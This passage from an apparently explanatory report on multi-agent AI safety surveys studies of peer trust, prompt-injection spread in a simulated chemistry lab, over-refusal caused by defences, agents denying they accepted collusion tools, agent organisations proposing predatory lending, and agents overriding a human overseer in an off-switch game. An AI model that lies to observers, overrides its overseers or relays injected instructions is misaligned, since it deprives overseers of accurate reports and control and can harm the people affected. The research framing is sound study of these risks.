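Zeng and Rudzicz also asked agents that had accepted a neutral offer whether they had done so. In 72 of 456 cases the agent denied it, and in 65 of those it also kept the tool. Nearly all the denials came when the agent had learned that the observer could see only its public report. Claude Sonnet 5 denied it every time under that condition, while Claude Opus 5 never did. Sonnet 5 also denied accepting some fair tools, so a denial is not always an attempt to hide collusion. An operator who wants to know which agents share a private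 channel should check the system's records instead of asking the agents.

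## How far an agent should trust its peers

An agent usually has to decide whether to trust a peer's request without the system records that an operator can use to check an agent's report. The peer may be honest, or an attacker may have taken it over. Trusting every peer and doubting every peer are both poor policies, because the harm from a mistake depends on what granting the request would allow.

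### The trust threshold

Suppose a peer is compromised with probability q. If the agent complies with the peer's request, it gains b when the peer is honest and loses L when it is not. Refusing is worth 0, and complying is worth

(1 − q)·b − q·L

which is positive only when

q < b/(b + L)

With b = 1 and L = 99, the agent should comply only if q is below 1%. With L = 4, the limit is 20%.

The agent may also be able to ask a person first, with a penalty of c. The table is for q = 5%, b = 1, c = 0.3 and a person who always recognises a malicious request.

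| Request | L | Limit on q | Comply | Refuse | Ask first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share a draft report within the team | 4 | 20% | 0.75 | 0 | 0.65 |
| Send the customer list to an outside address | 99 | 1% | −4.00 | 0 | 0.65 |

The peer is equally trustworthy in both rows, but the agent should share the draft and ask about the customer list, so no general level of suspicion gives the right answer to both requests. Sharing the draft and asking about the list earns 1.40 in total, while always complying loses 3.25 and always refusing earns nothing.

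Yang and colleagues point out that the damage depends on what authority an attacker can reach through an agent, which can include the permissions of its peers. An estimate of L therefore has to account for those permissions as well as the agent's own.

Current models differ widely in how well they make such decisions. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) tested seven models on 324 scenarios that stated the costs and probabilities needed to calculate the best choice at each of three stages. GPT-5.6 Sol chose correctly at every stage in 96.9% of scenarios, Claude Sonnet 5 in 62.3% and Qwen3.8 27B in 56.5%.

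The weaker models often bought tests that were not worth the cost. In 32 scenarios, the best first move was to test neither partner, but Sonnet 5 bought a test in 29 of them and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 26. In one case, six of the seven models bought a test that cost 0.30 and reduced later expected losses by only 0.046. Some models also skipped useful tests.

Telling a model the exact probabilities did not reliably help. In a smaller set of scenarios, GPT-6 Luna corrected four of its six mistakes when given the probabilities, but made three new ones. An agent can therefore be given q and still choose badly. The partners in this benchmark were mostly unreliable rather than malicious, so an agent facing an attacker would have the harder job of also estimating q.

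### The multi-agent security tax

A defence that makes agents more suspicious can also make them refuse harmless requests. *Multi-Agent Security Tax* (Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues, 2025) measured both effects in a simulated chemistry laboratory run by seven agents. A manager agent called Atlas received the research goal and assigned work to the others, including Deng, which controlled the laboratory robot.

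After the agents started work, the researchers sent a malicious instruction to one of the five agents other than Atlas and Deng. It was meant to make the robot cause an explosion. In one undefended run, the agent Faraday passed the instruction to Curie, who passed it to Atlas, who ordered Deng to carry it out. The agents reworded the message as they passed it on, so it reached Deng as an ordinary order from the manager.

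The researchers tested four defences, applying each to every agent:

- Passive instructions told the agents to beware of suspicious messages.
- Active instructions also told them to stop malicious instructions from spreading.
- Passive "vaccines" gave each agent a false memory of having refused a malicious request.
- Active vaccines gave it a false memory of having refused such a request and warned the others.

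None of the defences mentioned explosions. The false memories came from unrelated situations, such as a request to send the laboratory's microscope to an outside address.

A separate experiment measured cooperation by giving six unusual but harmless instructions to each of 30 agents with message histories from normal runs. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of attacked runs that ended without an explosion, then the percentage of harmless instructions that the agents followed.

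| Model | No defence | Passive instructions | Active instructions | Passive vaccine | Active vaccine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 86.1 / 91.7 | 72.2 / 80.0 | 66.7 / 87.8 | 94.4 / 97.2 | 80.6 / 95.6 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.1 / 64.4 | 100 / 29.4 | 100 / 42.8 | 94.4 / 63.9 | 91.7 / 62.8 |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | 80.6 / 97.8 | 94.4 / 68.3 | 91.7 / 74.4 | 77.8 / 96.7 | 97.2 / 97.2 |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 80.6 / 91.7 | 100 / 26.1 | 100 / 16.7 | 100 / 91.7 | 94.4 / 92.2 |
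| GPT-4o mini | 50.0 / 92.2 | 69.4 / 63.9 | 80.6 / 77.8 | 50.0 / 91.1 | 86.1 / 90.6 |
| Average | 76.7 / 87.1 | 87.2 / 52.3 | 87.8 / 60.7 | 83.3 / 87.5 | 90.0 / 87.6 |

On average, the passive instructions prevented explosions in about 11 more runs out of 100 but reduced cooperation by 35 percentage points. With active instructions, the August version of GPT-4o became perfectly safe in these tests but refused five out of six harmless requests. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, both kinds of instruction increased explosions and reduced cooperation.

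Whether such a defence is worth having depends on the stakes. For the August GPT-4o, active instructions prevented 19.4 explosions per 100 attacked runs and lost 75 harmless requests per 100. If attacks and harmless requests occur in the proportions q and 1 − q, the defence pays for itself when

0.194·q·L > 0.75·(1 − q)·b

With b = 1, this requires attacks to make up about 4% of the total if L = 99, and about 49% if L = 4. The calculation is rough because it combines two separate experiments, but it shows how a defence that suits an explosives risk could be a poor choice for routine office work.

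The vaccines barely reduced cooperation, so agents can be made more secure without becoming much less cooperative. Active vaccines also had the best average safety, with 162 safe runs out of 180, but active instructions were close behind with 158. A plausible reason for the difference in cooperation is that an example shows an agent what a malicious request looks like, while a general warning leaves it to treat anything unusual as suspicious.

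Peigné and colleagues tested simple attacks on models from 2023 and 2024. They measured cooperation by the agents' willingness to follow odd instructions and did not check whether the laboratory finished its work. All four defences changed what the agents read but not how the models were trained, so the experiment does not show how training against attackers would affect cooperation.

### The lying scout and the hidden fact

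Two experiments in Anthropic's study of multi-agent systems test for opposite mistakes. The first measures gullibility in a listener agent that makes 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take, about a world it can't see. It relies on partly overlapping reports from four scripted scouts. One scout lies at a fixed rate about facts that affect the listener's decisions. Nobody tells the listener that a scout may be unreliable, but the lies eventually contradict what honest scouts report.

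Anthropic compared the models with two simple rules. One averages all the reports, and the other ignores a scout once two others have contradicted it. As the liar lied more often, Mythos 5 kept choosing the right route about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to about 62%. Newer models generally came closer to the rule that ignores contradicted scouts.

The second experiment, called a hidden profile, measures whether a group listens to a member who knows something the others don't. Four agents discuss two options, such as two job candidates, and then vote. The facts they all have favour the wrong option, but facts known only to individual agents show that the other is better. Each model played 400 episodes.

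Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose the better option about 85% of the time. Groups of the other models did so 17–36% of the time, although a single agent with all the facts was almost always right. If four agents voted by tossing coins, the better option would get at least three votes 31% of the time, so even after discussion, most of these groups did no better than chance or only slightly better.

Some of these failures began when the agent that had the decisive fact never mentioned it, or dropped the subject once the others agreed. Making the other agents more trusting would not help if they never heard the fact.

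When the fact does come up, a simple model shows why a uniform change in trust can't fix both problems. Suppose an agent accepts, with probability a, a claim that only one peer makes. If the peer is a lying scout, the agent should reject the claim, so it is correct with probability 1 − a. If the peer holds the decisive fact, the agent should accept the claim, so it is correct with probability a. At a = 0.3, the agent is correct in 70% of the first cases and 30% of the second, and at a = 0.6 it is correct in 40% and 60%. The average of the two rates is 50% at every value of a.

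To do better on both, the agent has to use a difference between the two cases. The scout's lie conflicts with other reports about the same thing, such as the speed of one route, whereas the decisive fact in a hidden profile is usually something nobody else has reported on. An agent should therefore become more suspicious when sources contradict each other about a fact they can all observe, but not merely because a claim has only one source.

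Mythos 5 did best in both experiments, so its advantage can't come from a higher or lower general level of trust. The experiments compared finished models, so they don't show which part of its training made the difference. Anthropic says that all its models understand in the abstract that sources have their own incentives and that agreement is not proof, but that they tend not to act on this unless prompted.

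### Training a model to change its mind

Training can teach a model both to resist bad persuasion and to accept good persuasion if it includes cases of each. In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) had pairs of models argue about trivia questions and generated several possible replies at each turn. They scored each reply by whether it was correct and whether it led to correct answers later. They then trained models to prefer the higher-scoring replies. Some models were trained only on cases where they should resist, some only on cases where they should accept, and some on an equal mix.

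In the test, the other side was wrong half the time and right half the time.

| Model and training | Kept a correct answer | Accepted a correction |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, original | 25.3% | 65.6% |
| Mistral 7B, resist only | 64.7% | 22.4% |
| Mistral 7B, balanced | 53.0% | 59.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 27.1% | 59.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, resist only | 54.7% | 19.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, balanced | 61.7% | 60.2% |
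| Llama 3.1 70B, original | 54.5% | 61.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, resist only | 50.7% | 13.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, balanced | 80.4% | 68.7% |

Training only to resist made the two smaller models less trusting overall. It made the largest model worse on both measures, partly because some training runs produced a model that refused to answer at all. Balanced training improved both Llama models on both measures. Since each comparison starts from the same model, this is good evidence that the choice of training cases caused the difference.

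Stengel-Eskin and colleagues found that they could predict whether the balanced model would change its answer almost entirely from how probable it considered its own answer and the alternative. How confident the other side sounded had no significant effect, so the model had not learned to judge the speaker. Relying on these probabilities is sensible for trivia, where the model often recognises the right answer when it sees it. It is much less useful when a peer asks for the customer list, because the model can't tell from its general knowledge whether the company approved the request.

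### Reputation and its limits

When an agent can't judge a claim from its content, it can look at the peer's record, but ordinary reinforcement learning does not reliably teach it to do so. Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Context Learning*, trained small models to answer questions with two peers, one always right and the other always wrong. The models could see five earlier rounds and received a reward only for a correct final answer.

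The researchers then swapped the peers' reliability, so that the previously reliable peer was wrong. If the models had learned to use the record, their accuracy should have collapsed. When the peers explained their reasoning, Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on mathematics problems fell only from 86.5% to 81.1%. The model had mostly learned to compare the current answers.

When both peers were wrong, the model's accuracy fell to 48.7%. If the peers gave only their answers, accuracy fell from 73.0% to 5.4%, although the same model trained to work alone scored 64.9%. One of the two peers was right in every training example, so the model never had to reject both answers.

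Zhou and colleagues address this by splitting the task into two steps. The model first sees only the earlier rounds and is rewarded for naming the most reliable peer. It then answers the new question using its own summary of the peers' records. This raised Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on the mathematics problems from 73.0% to 81.1% without the peers' reasoning, and from 86.5% to 100% with it. Adding the same reward without separating the steps made the model worse, because it found shortcuts in the current answers.

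A model that relies on reputation is vulnerable when a reliable peer becomes unreliable. With the two-step method, swapping which peers were reliable reduced Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy by more than 40%. The researchers acknowledge that agents may rely too much on a peer that an attacker later compromises.

An agent can limit this danger by applying the trust threshold. Suppose a peer has sent 200 honest messages. A standard estimate, which adds one good and one bad message to the record, puts q, the chance that the next message is bad, at 1/202, or about 0.5%. That is below the 1% limit for a request with b = 1 and L = 99. But if there is a 2% chance that an attacker has taken over the peer since its last message, q is at least 2% despite the good record, and the agent should not comply without a further check. An attacker could also build a good record through small favours and then use it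 to get one harmful request accepted.

Models may also give a peer's track record more weight than it deserves. Song, Pala and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure*, varied how often peers had agreed with a model in earlier rounds of a quiz. When the peers then gave a plausible wrong answer, Qwen2.5-14B kept its correct answer 67.5% of the time if they had never agreed with it, but 54.0% if they always had. Reinforcement learning raised the 54.0% only to 57.7%. The track record reflected agreement with the model rather than accuracy, so a peer could gain influence just by agreeing with it.

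Reputation also requires stable identities. Yang and colleagues note that systems that create new agents during a task must decide how much trust those agents inherit. A new subagent has no record, and if it inherits the record of the orchestrator that created it, a compromised orchestrator can produce any number of trusted subagents.

### Verified senders and questions to a human

Developers can train models to give messages different levels of authority depending on their source. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) describe how OpenAI trained GPT-5-Mini to rank system, developer, user and tool instructions when they conflict. Some of the training examples came from attacks that adapted during training. The model's average score for following the ranking under attack rose from 84.1% to 94.1% across 16 benchmarks, and its rate of unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6% to 0.7%.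 It also became more helpful in general safety tests.

This method needs a reliable label on each message, which authenticated channels can provide. A verified label identifies the sender of a request but doesn't show whether a stranger's email misled that sender.

The agent therefore also needs to know what its principal has authorised. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) tested filters on professional-looking emails, some of which claimed a permission the user had not given. One filter, Prompt Guard 2, scored 0.59 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It received only the email, so it could not check what the user had authorised.

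Asking a human can supply the missing information, but models have to learn when to do it. In the attack on Hugging Face, no agent tried to alert anyone. *RAISED* (2026) describes the opposite fault in a model trained to resist prompt injection. The user had authorised the model to change a password and told it to finish the whole job. The original model read the verification code through its tools and completed the change, but the defended model stopped and asked the user for the code.

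Asking a person is better than complying when q·L > c, the same condition as for checking a peer's message, and better than refusing only when (1 − q)·b > c. A developer could build this into training by penalizing the agent slightly for every question and heavily for every harmful act. The penalty per question should probably rise with the number the agent asks, because a person who receives hundreds a day is likely to start approving requests without reading them. The table's assumption that the person catches every malicious request would then be false.

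### Resisting peers and accepting correction

Training an agent to resist persuasive peers might also teach it to resist its own principals, such as a user who tells it to stop or to undo what it has done. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues warn that their own method could make models less controllable, or more "stubborn". Their resist-only training produced a version of this problem, reducing the 70B model's acceptance of valid corrections from 61.5% to 13.7%. However, those corrections were trivia facts from another model, not orders from a principal.

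The closest direct evidence comes from *Meta-SecAlign* (2025), a study of training against prompt injection. When the malicious instruction always came last in the training examples, the model learned to ignore whatever instruction came last. In some conversations this was the user's own request, and the model returned an empty answer. Placing the malicious instructions at random positions reduced the problem by encouraging the model to rely on the type of message rather than its position. The result shows that defensive training can accidentally make a model ignore its principal, but not that it teaches the model to oppose correction.

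*Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026) offers evidence that training in deference also carries over from one situation to another. Training models to be more sycophantic weakened their refusals when users pressured them, and a modified form of the training recovered more than half of the loss. By the same reasoning, training a model to be less agreeable might weaken its obedience, but this experiment involved users rather than peers and did not test whether models obey corrections.

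The objection is strongest when a correction arrives through a peer. If a user tells an orchestrator to stop a job, the subagents hear about it only from the orchestrator. A subagent trained to distrust its peers could keep working, and labeling verified user messages would not help because this message comes from the orchestrator.

The trust threshold suggests a partial answer, because stopping usually does little harm. Suppose that obeying a real order to stop prevents damage worth 99, while obeying a false one wastes work worth 1. With b = 99 and L = 1, the agent should stop unless it is more than 99% sure that the order is false. It can follow this rule and still refuse to release the customer list to a peer that is 98% likely to be honest. Some jobs, such as a backup or a security monitor, are exceptions because an attacker could do real harm by stopping them with a false order.

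Developers would have to train agents on genuine corrections that look as unexpected as the attacks. To test whether agents that learn to resist peers also resist their principals, developers could train two copies of a model that differ only in their exposure to malicious peers. They would then give both the same orders to stop, some directly from the user and some through an orchestrator.

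## When a group of agents can be treated as one, and when it cannot

Developers mostly train and test models one at a time. This would be enough if a group of well-behaved agents always acted like one well-behaved agent. A team can be treated as a single agent under certain conditions, but real groups rarely meet them. A group can also fail because its members are so alike that they all make the same mistake.

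### The case for treating a team as one agent

The strongest case assumes four conditions:

- All the agents have the same reward.
- They can send each other truthful messages at no cost.
- They pool everything they observe.
- No attacker controls any of them.

Such a team can carry out any plan that a single agent controlling everything could. Each member works out the best joint action from the pooled information and does its own part. If several joint actions are equally good, the members also need a common way to choose one, as the players in the lever game do, though copies of one model probably already have one.

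Let hᵢ stand for everything agent i has observed so far. A single agent in control of the whole team uses one policy, π, to choose all the actions:

(a₁, …, aₙ) = π(h₁, …, hₙ)

This is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It is called partially observable because even the combined observations may not reveal the full state of the environment. In the decentralised version, the Dec-POMDP, each agent has its own policy and sees only its own history:

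aᵢ = πᵢ(hᵢ)

A single agent could always copy a decentralised team by ignoring some of its information, but the team can't always copy the single agent. The best decentralised team can therefore match the single agent's expected reward but never exceed it. (This assumes that the single agent can handle all the information. Real models have limited context and time, which is why Kimi K2.5 did better with subagents than alone.)

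The reward can be a bad one even when the group matches a single agent perfectly. A single agent trained on the reward in the deployment-key example would have the same incentive to break the outside team's service.

### Removing the conditions

Suppose agents A and B release software together. A sees the test results and B sees a security scan. Each check passes 80% of the time, independently of the other. To release a change, A has to install the new code and B has to switch users over to it. Releasing a change that passed both checks is worth 10, and releasing one that failed either check is worth −30. If only one agent acts, the service partly breaks, which is worth −5. Doing nothing is worth 0.

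If the agents pool their information, they both act only when both checks are good, which happens 64% of the time and gives an average of 6.4. Without messages, each agent does best by acting when its own check is good. They still complete every sound release, but 32% of the time only one of them acts, which lowers the average to 4.8.

There are four possible combinations of check results and four possible joint actions, so a single agent could follow any of 4⁴ = 256 plans. Two agents that can't exchange messages have only four plans each, which makes 16 pairs of plans. The best of the 256 plans is not among those 16, because it requires A's action to depend on a scan that only B can see.

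| Condition removed | What happens | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| None | Both agents act only when both checks are good | 6.4 |
| Pooled information | Each agent acts on its own check | 4.8 |
| One reward | B is rewarded for every completed release, so it always reports a clean scan | 1.6 |
| No compromised member | B lies about the scan, acts when it should not and fails to act when it should | −9.0 |

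If only A reports its result, the average is 5.6, so each agent's reports add 0.8 to the average. A team under a strict token limit may leave out some reports.

Anthropic's hidden-profile experiment showed that a common goal and a way to communicate are not enough to make real agents pool what they know. Anthropic also told swarms of agents to build a text-based fantasy game over 12 hours, using a shared forum and code repository. In swarms running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the share of proposed changes that the agents merged into the game fell steeply as the swarms grew from 10 to 80 agents. Many changes conflicted with one another, and the agents abandoned them.

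Agents running Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged more of their work, but mostly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents both worked on shared files and merged most of their changes. Assigning roles or appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference, and all the games were bad.

### Acceptable parts and an unacceptable whole

A safety test checks whether an agent acts acceptably given what it can see. Suppose three agents at a hospital each publish a table for researchers. One table lists patients' ages, another their postcodes and the third their diagnoses, all under the same record numbers. No table identifies anyone by itself, but a reader who joins them can work out who has which disease.

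Each agent i can choose an action from Sᵢ, the set of actions that are acceptable given what it sees, while the joint action falls outside S, the set of acceptable joint actions. A single agent publishing all three tables would at least have the information to notice the problem. Someone who wants a harmful result can therefore split the task among several agents, in parts that each look harmless.

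Anderson points out that a group may lack a safety property that all its members have, and that it may have a dangerous capability that none of them has. He also gives two ways to describe a group that behaves worse than its members would alone. Contact with the group may have made each agent worse, or the group may itself be an agent that is less aligned than its members. The descriptions overlap, but they suggest different tests. To check whether individual agents have changed, a developer can test them again outside the group. If each one then behaves well, the fault probably lies in how the group divides its work and passes on information.

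### AI organisations compared with single agents

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of whether aligned agents remain aligned when they work as a group. It compares a single agent with an "AI organization", a group of agents with different roles and a common goal, using the same model and the same 12 tasks for both. Each task created a conflict between a business goal and ethical behaviour.

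Ten tasks were requests to a consultancy, based on large enforcement actions by ten US federal agencies. In one, a bank wanted to earn more from consumer loans. Agents playing managers, specialists and interns worked on a proposal by email. The single agent received a list of the same roles and had to simulate their discussion before writing its own proposal.

A language model scored each proposal from 1 to 7 on several criteria, and the researchers rescaled the scores from 0 to 1. The business criteria came from consulting competitions and covered problem focus, innovation, actionability, cost savings, speed and value. The eight ethics criteria included dignity, non-discrimination and personal freedoms. They were adapted from the constitution Anthropic uses to train Claude, so the ethics score measured how well a proposal followed the developer's own standard.

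The other two tasks were for a software team made up of a project manager and programmers, and the researchers scored them by running the finished code:

- A news recommender had to choose 50 articles that would attract as many views as possible. The researchers gave misinformation higher expected views, and the ethics score depended on how much of it the program recommended.
- A hospital program had to decide which patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one. The business score depended on the average cost and the ethics score on how many sepsis cases the program missed.

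On average, organisations running Claude Opus 4.1 had higher business scores and lower ethics scores than single agents. Shen and colleagues report in a blog summary that, for the bank, the single agent scored 0.1 on business and 1.0 on ethics. It refused to target the most profitable customers, saying this would be predatory lending, and suggested financial health programmes instead. The organisation scored 0.8 on business and 0.35 on ethics. It proposed finding customers in low-income areas and offering them loans that refinanced automatically, along with a plan to minimise scrutiny from regulators.

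Across the consulting tasks, single agents scored 2.92 points higher than groups on the 7-point ethics scale. Refusals explain part of this gap, because single agents refused more often and a refusal earned a perfect ethics score. The gap was still 2.27 points after the researchers removed all refusals.

Human raters also found the organisations' proposals less ethical, with an average of 0.38 against 0.72. They rated 74 of the proposals without knowing which system had written them, and were ordinary workers rather than experts in ethics or law. The language model's averages were 0.42 and 0.85, so it may have exaggerated the gap somewhat.

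### Where the ethical concerns went

The transcripts suggest that the organisations failed to pool information. Agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, while agents responsible for web searches or financial projections did their assigned work. Some of these narrower agents ignored emails about ethics and then stopped writing to the agents that had sent them. The final proposal therefore left out concerns that some agents had raised.

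In the news task, 30 of 50 single agents combined a language model with fixed safeguards, such as filters for sensational headlines, whereas 37 of 50 software teams relied on a language model, almost always without explicit safeguards. In one team, a programmer devised a strategy that maximised misinformation and asked a colleague to approve it. The colleague, who had written a more balanced program, approved it without objecting. Shen and colleagues found that adding a review step alone did not close the gap between teams and single agents.

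Across 90 versions of the consultancy, changing the number of agents (from 3 to 16), the hierarchy and the contact lists had little effect on the ethics score. The score depended more on how many agents had ordinary instructions and how many had instructions to ignore ethics.

Replacing the model made a much larger difference. The table gives the organisation's score minus the single agent's, so a negative ethics figure means the organisation did worse.

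| Setting | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 | Business, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consulting | −0.483 | −0.045 | +0.550 | +0.062 |
| Sepsis | −0.154 | −0.007 | +0.163 | +0.013 |
| News | −0.142 | −0.142 | +0.087 | +0.098 |

With Claude Opus 4.5, the gap between the single agent and the organisation nearly disappeared in consulting and the sepsis task. In the news task, both became more ethical by about 0.21, so the gap stayed the same. A better-behaved model can therefore make an organisation behave better, but a developer has to test the organisation to know whether it does.

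Where the ethics gap closed, the business advantage almost disappeared too. The earlier organisations had probably gained much of that advantage by accepting options that a single agent rejected. This was not true of every run, since some organisations found proposals for the bank that scored high on ethics and had moderate business value.

Among the other models, Sonnet 4 showed a gap similar to that of Opus 4.1, but GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics in both arrangements and showed no general gap. GPT-5-Mini did worse as an organisation even on business, because its agents often failed to follow instructions, such as those on email format.

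The comparison is good evidence that the arrangement caused the gap in Opus 4.1, because both arrangements used the same model. It does not show which part of a model's training prevents such a gap. Anthropic tested Opus 4.5 specifically for safety as an agent, but Opus 4.5 also differs from Opus 4.1 in many other ways.

### Agents that defer to people only when alone

An agent is corrigible if it lets people oversee, correct or stop it. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) shows mathematically that two agents can each be corrigible alone and still override their overseer when they act together. Its model extends an earlier one in which a single agent can act at once, ask a human first, or switch itself off.

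The agent is uncertain about u, the value of its action to everyone involved. It believes that u follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The human knows the true value but makes mistakes, and approves the action with probability

e^(u/β) / (e^(u/β) + 1)

where a larger β means more mistakes. Asking protects the agent from doing something harmful, because the human will usually stop it. But the human will also sometimes stop a good action. For an agent with these beliefs, asking is at least as good as acting or switching off when

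|μ| ≤ σ²/(2β)

An agent therefore defers if it is uncertain enough about its action and the human is reliable enough. With σ² = 1 and β = 1, the limit on the expected value is 0.5, so an agent that expects a value of 0.48 will still defer.

Now suppose agents A and B each control an advertising campaign, and one marketing manager can stop either. If both campaigns run, they share a budget and the company earns 0.4u_A + 0.6u_B. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's to be worth −0.48, with a variance of 1 for both. They choose at the same time without communicating. In the table, "launch" means overriding the manager, and each cell gives the result A expects, then the result B expects.

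| | B launches | B asks | B scraps its campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| A launches | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| A asks | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| A scraps its campaign | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

If B scraps its campaign, A prefers to ask, because asking gives it an expected result of 0.49 instead of 0.48. B would do the same if A scrapped its campaign, so each agent is corrigible alone. If both ask, however, A can raise its expected result from 0.39 to 0.41 by launching. B then does better by launching too (0.10 instead of 0.03). Once B launches, A would rather launch than ask (−0.10 instead of −0.18). The only Nash equilibrium in which neither agent chooses at random is for both to launch, overriding the manager, although both expect a worse result than if both had asked.

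A launches because the manager might otherwise run only B's campaign, which A expects to lose money. If B launches, A's own launch changes the company's result by 0.4(u_A − u_B). B's campaign reduces the uncertainty that made A willing to defer, so the variance of this change is only 0.32 and the limit for deferring is 0.16. A expects the change to be worth 0.384, which is above that limit.

Pooling information would remove this failure. If both agents had the same beliefs, they could not both expect to gain by overriding the manager, because each gains only if its own campaign is sufficiently better than the other's. But shared beliefs are not always enough. Suppose both agents expect each campaign to be worth 0.4 and running both to add another 0.15. If one agent launches, the other's launch is worth 0.55, which is above the limit of 0.5, so it is an equilibrium for both to override the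 manager.

Agrawal and colleagues prove that corrigibility does carry over if the value of both actions together is exactly the sum of their separate values. The other agent's contribution then cancels out of each agent's decision. With even a small departure from this sum, such as the extra 0.15, the result may not hold for agents near the limit.

Agents can also stop deferring because their rewards differ. In an earlier version of the paper, Agrawal and colleagues describe AI systems that defend two rival nations against a cyber threat. If both systems wait for human approval, each nation gets a payoff of 6. If both act at once, each gets 3. If only one acts, its nation gets 4 and the other gets 2. It is an equilibrium for both to wait, and also for both to act. If p is the chance that the rival acts, the expected payoff is 6 − 4p for waiting and 4 − p for acting, so a system should wait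 only if p is below two thirds.

These results are proofs about idealised agents, and Agrawal and colleagues did not test language models. The advertising example also requires a fallible manager and agents that can override it. A platform could prevent overrides, whatever the agents believed, by withholding the credential for launching campaigns until the manager approves.

### Twenty agents and a 5% error rate

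Agents that reason in the same way avoid many disagreements, but they also tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose 20 agents each have a 5% chance of making a certain error. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one agent makes it is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

and the chance that all 20 make it is 0.05²⁰, or about 1 in 10²⁶. If their errors are fully correlated, either all the agents make it or none do.

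| | Independent | Fully correlated |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of errors | 1 | 1 |
| At least one agent errs | 64% | 5% |
| More than half err | About 1 in 2 billion | 5% |
| All 20 err | Practically never | 5% |

Correlated errors are an advantage when a single error is enough to cause the harm. If 20 agents hold the same password and each has a 5% chance of leaking it, the chance of a leak is 64% if their errors are independent but only 5% if they are fully correlated. Correlation is dangerous, however, when the agents are supposed to check one another. A majority vote would almost never be wrong if their errors were independent, but it would be wrong as often as a single agent if they were fully correlated.

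Even a small shared cause of error can make a majority vote less reliable. Suppose each of 20 agents is wrong 5% of the time. In 1% of cases, something misleads all of them at once, and their other errors are independent. The majority is then wrong about 1% of the time, even though four fifths of each agent's errors are independent.

### Identical choices by copies

Copies of one model can make very similar choices even when they have many options. In an early version of Anthropic's game-building experiment, 18 of 30 agents that started at the same time named their code branch "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked a swarm to create something impressive, more than half the agents built either a ray tracer, which draws realistic images, or a compiler that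 could compile itself. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures, although they could have warned each other.

Agents that all use the same strategy for a limited resource can bring down a system, though using the same name for a branch is harmless. Anthropic had agents manage job queues on a system with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate. They soon wrote programs that requested a place in the queue up to 30 times a second. This might have helped a single agent get its work through sooner, but all of them did it, and in one run the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted only 117 jobs.

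Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more, because they will have different histories and run on different models. Copies can also diverge if they have the means and a reason to divide their work. In another experiment, 45 agents with identical prompts shared a forum while looking for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. They built their own tools and came to specialise in different kinds of flaw.

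The swarm found 266 flaws, while agents working independently on assigned sections of the code found 21 with about a quarter as many tokens. Twelve flaws appeared in both sets. About half of the flaws the swarm found were outside the sections the independent agents had searched. Inside those sections, the two methods found similar numbers of flaws per token, so the forum did not make the search much more efficient there. But the experiment shows that copies given the same instructions can still take on different work.

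### When the size of a group changes its choice

A group of copies can also reach a decision that none of its members would favour alone. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) studied this with a naming game. In each round, two randomly chosen agents each pick one of two words. Both gain points if their words match and lose points if they don't. Agents remember only their own recent rounds, but a whole population can still settle on one word.

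The researchers used pairs of words with social meaning, such as "her" and "his", and populations in which every agent ran on the same model. For large populations, they first recorded how likely the model was to choose each word for every possible memory, then used those probabilities in simulations. In groups of 24, they saw three effects:

- The group strengthened a preference that its members already had.
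- Members with no preference formed a group that nearly always favoured one word.
- The group settled on the word that its members had individually disfavoured.

Agents on all four models began with nearly identical preferences between "her" and "his", but groups of Qwen and Phi agents settled on "her", while groups of GPT-4o and Llama agents settled on "his".

Larger groups were more predictable. In a small group, a few lucky matches early on can decide the result. In a large group, this luck averages out, and a slight tendency in how agents respond to their memories decides the result almost every time. Similarly, if each voter has a 55% chance of choosing a word, that word wins 59% of the time with 5 voters and 99.9% of the time with 1,001.

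The group size at which the result became certain ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. Llama agents individually preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more reversed this preference, so a test with five agents would have missed the reversal.

The study has since appeared in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, according to Quadir at City St George's, University of London. It measures bias as a mismatch between individual and group choices, and neither of the two words the agents choose between is harmful. It did not test groups that mixed different models, or agents doing real tasks. It is therefore good evidence that group size can change a result, but it doesn't show how often larger groups become less safe.

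*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) measured how an agent's choice between two opinions depended on the group's current view, using three models and groups of 20 to 500 agents. As groups grew, the majority's influence stayed about the same or became stronger, while the agents' own leaning tended to weaken. Larger groups may therefore be slightly easier to push towards a bad opinion, although the researchers are cautious about this.

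### How far misaligned ideas spread

If agents follow their peers this readily, one agent with a harmful goal might convert a whole group. Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues tested this in *Mind Viruses* (2026) and concluded that the risk is real but currently limited.

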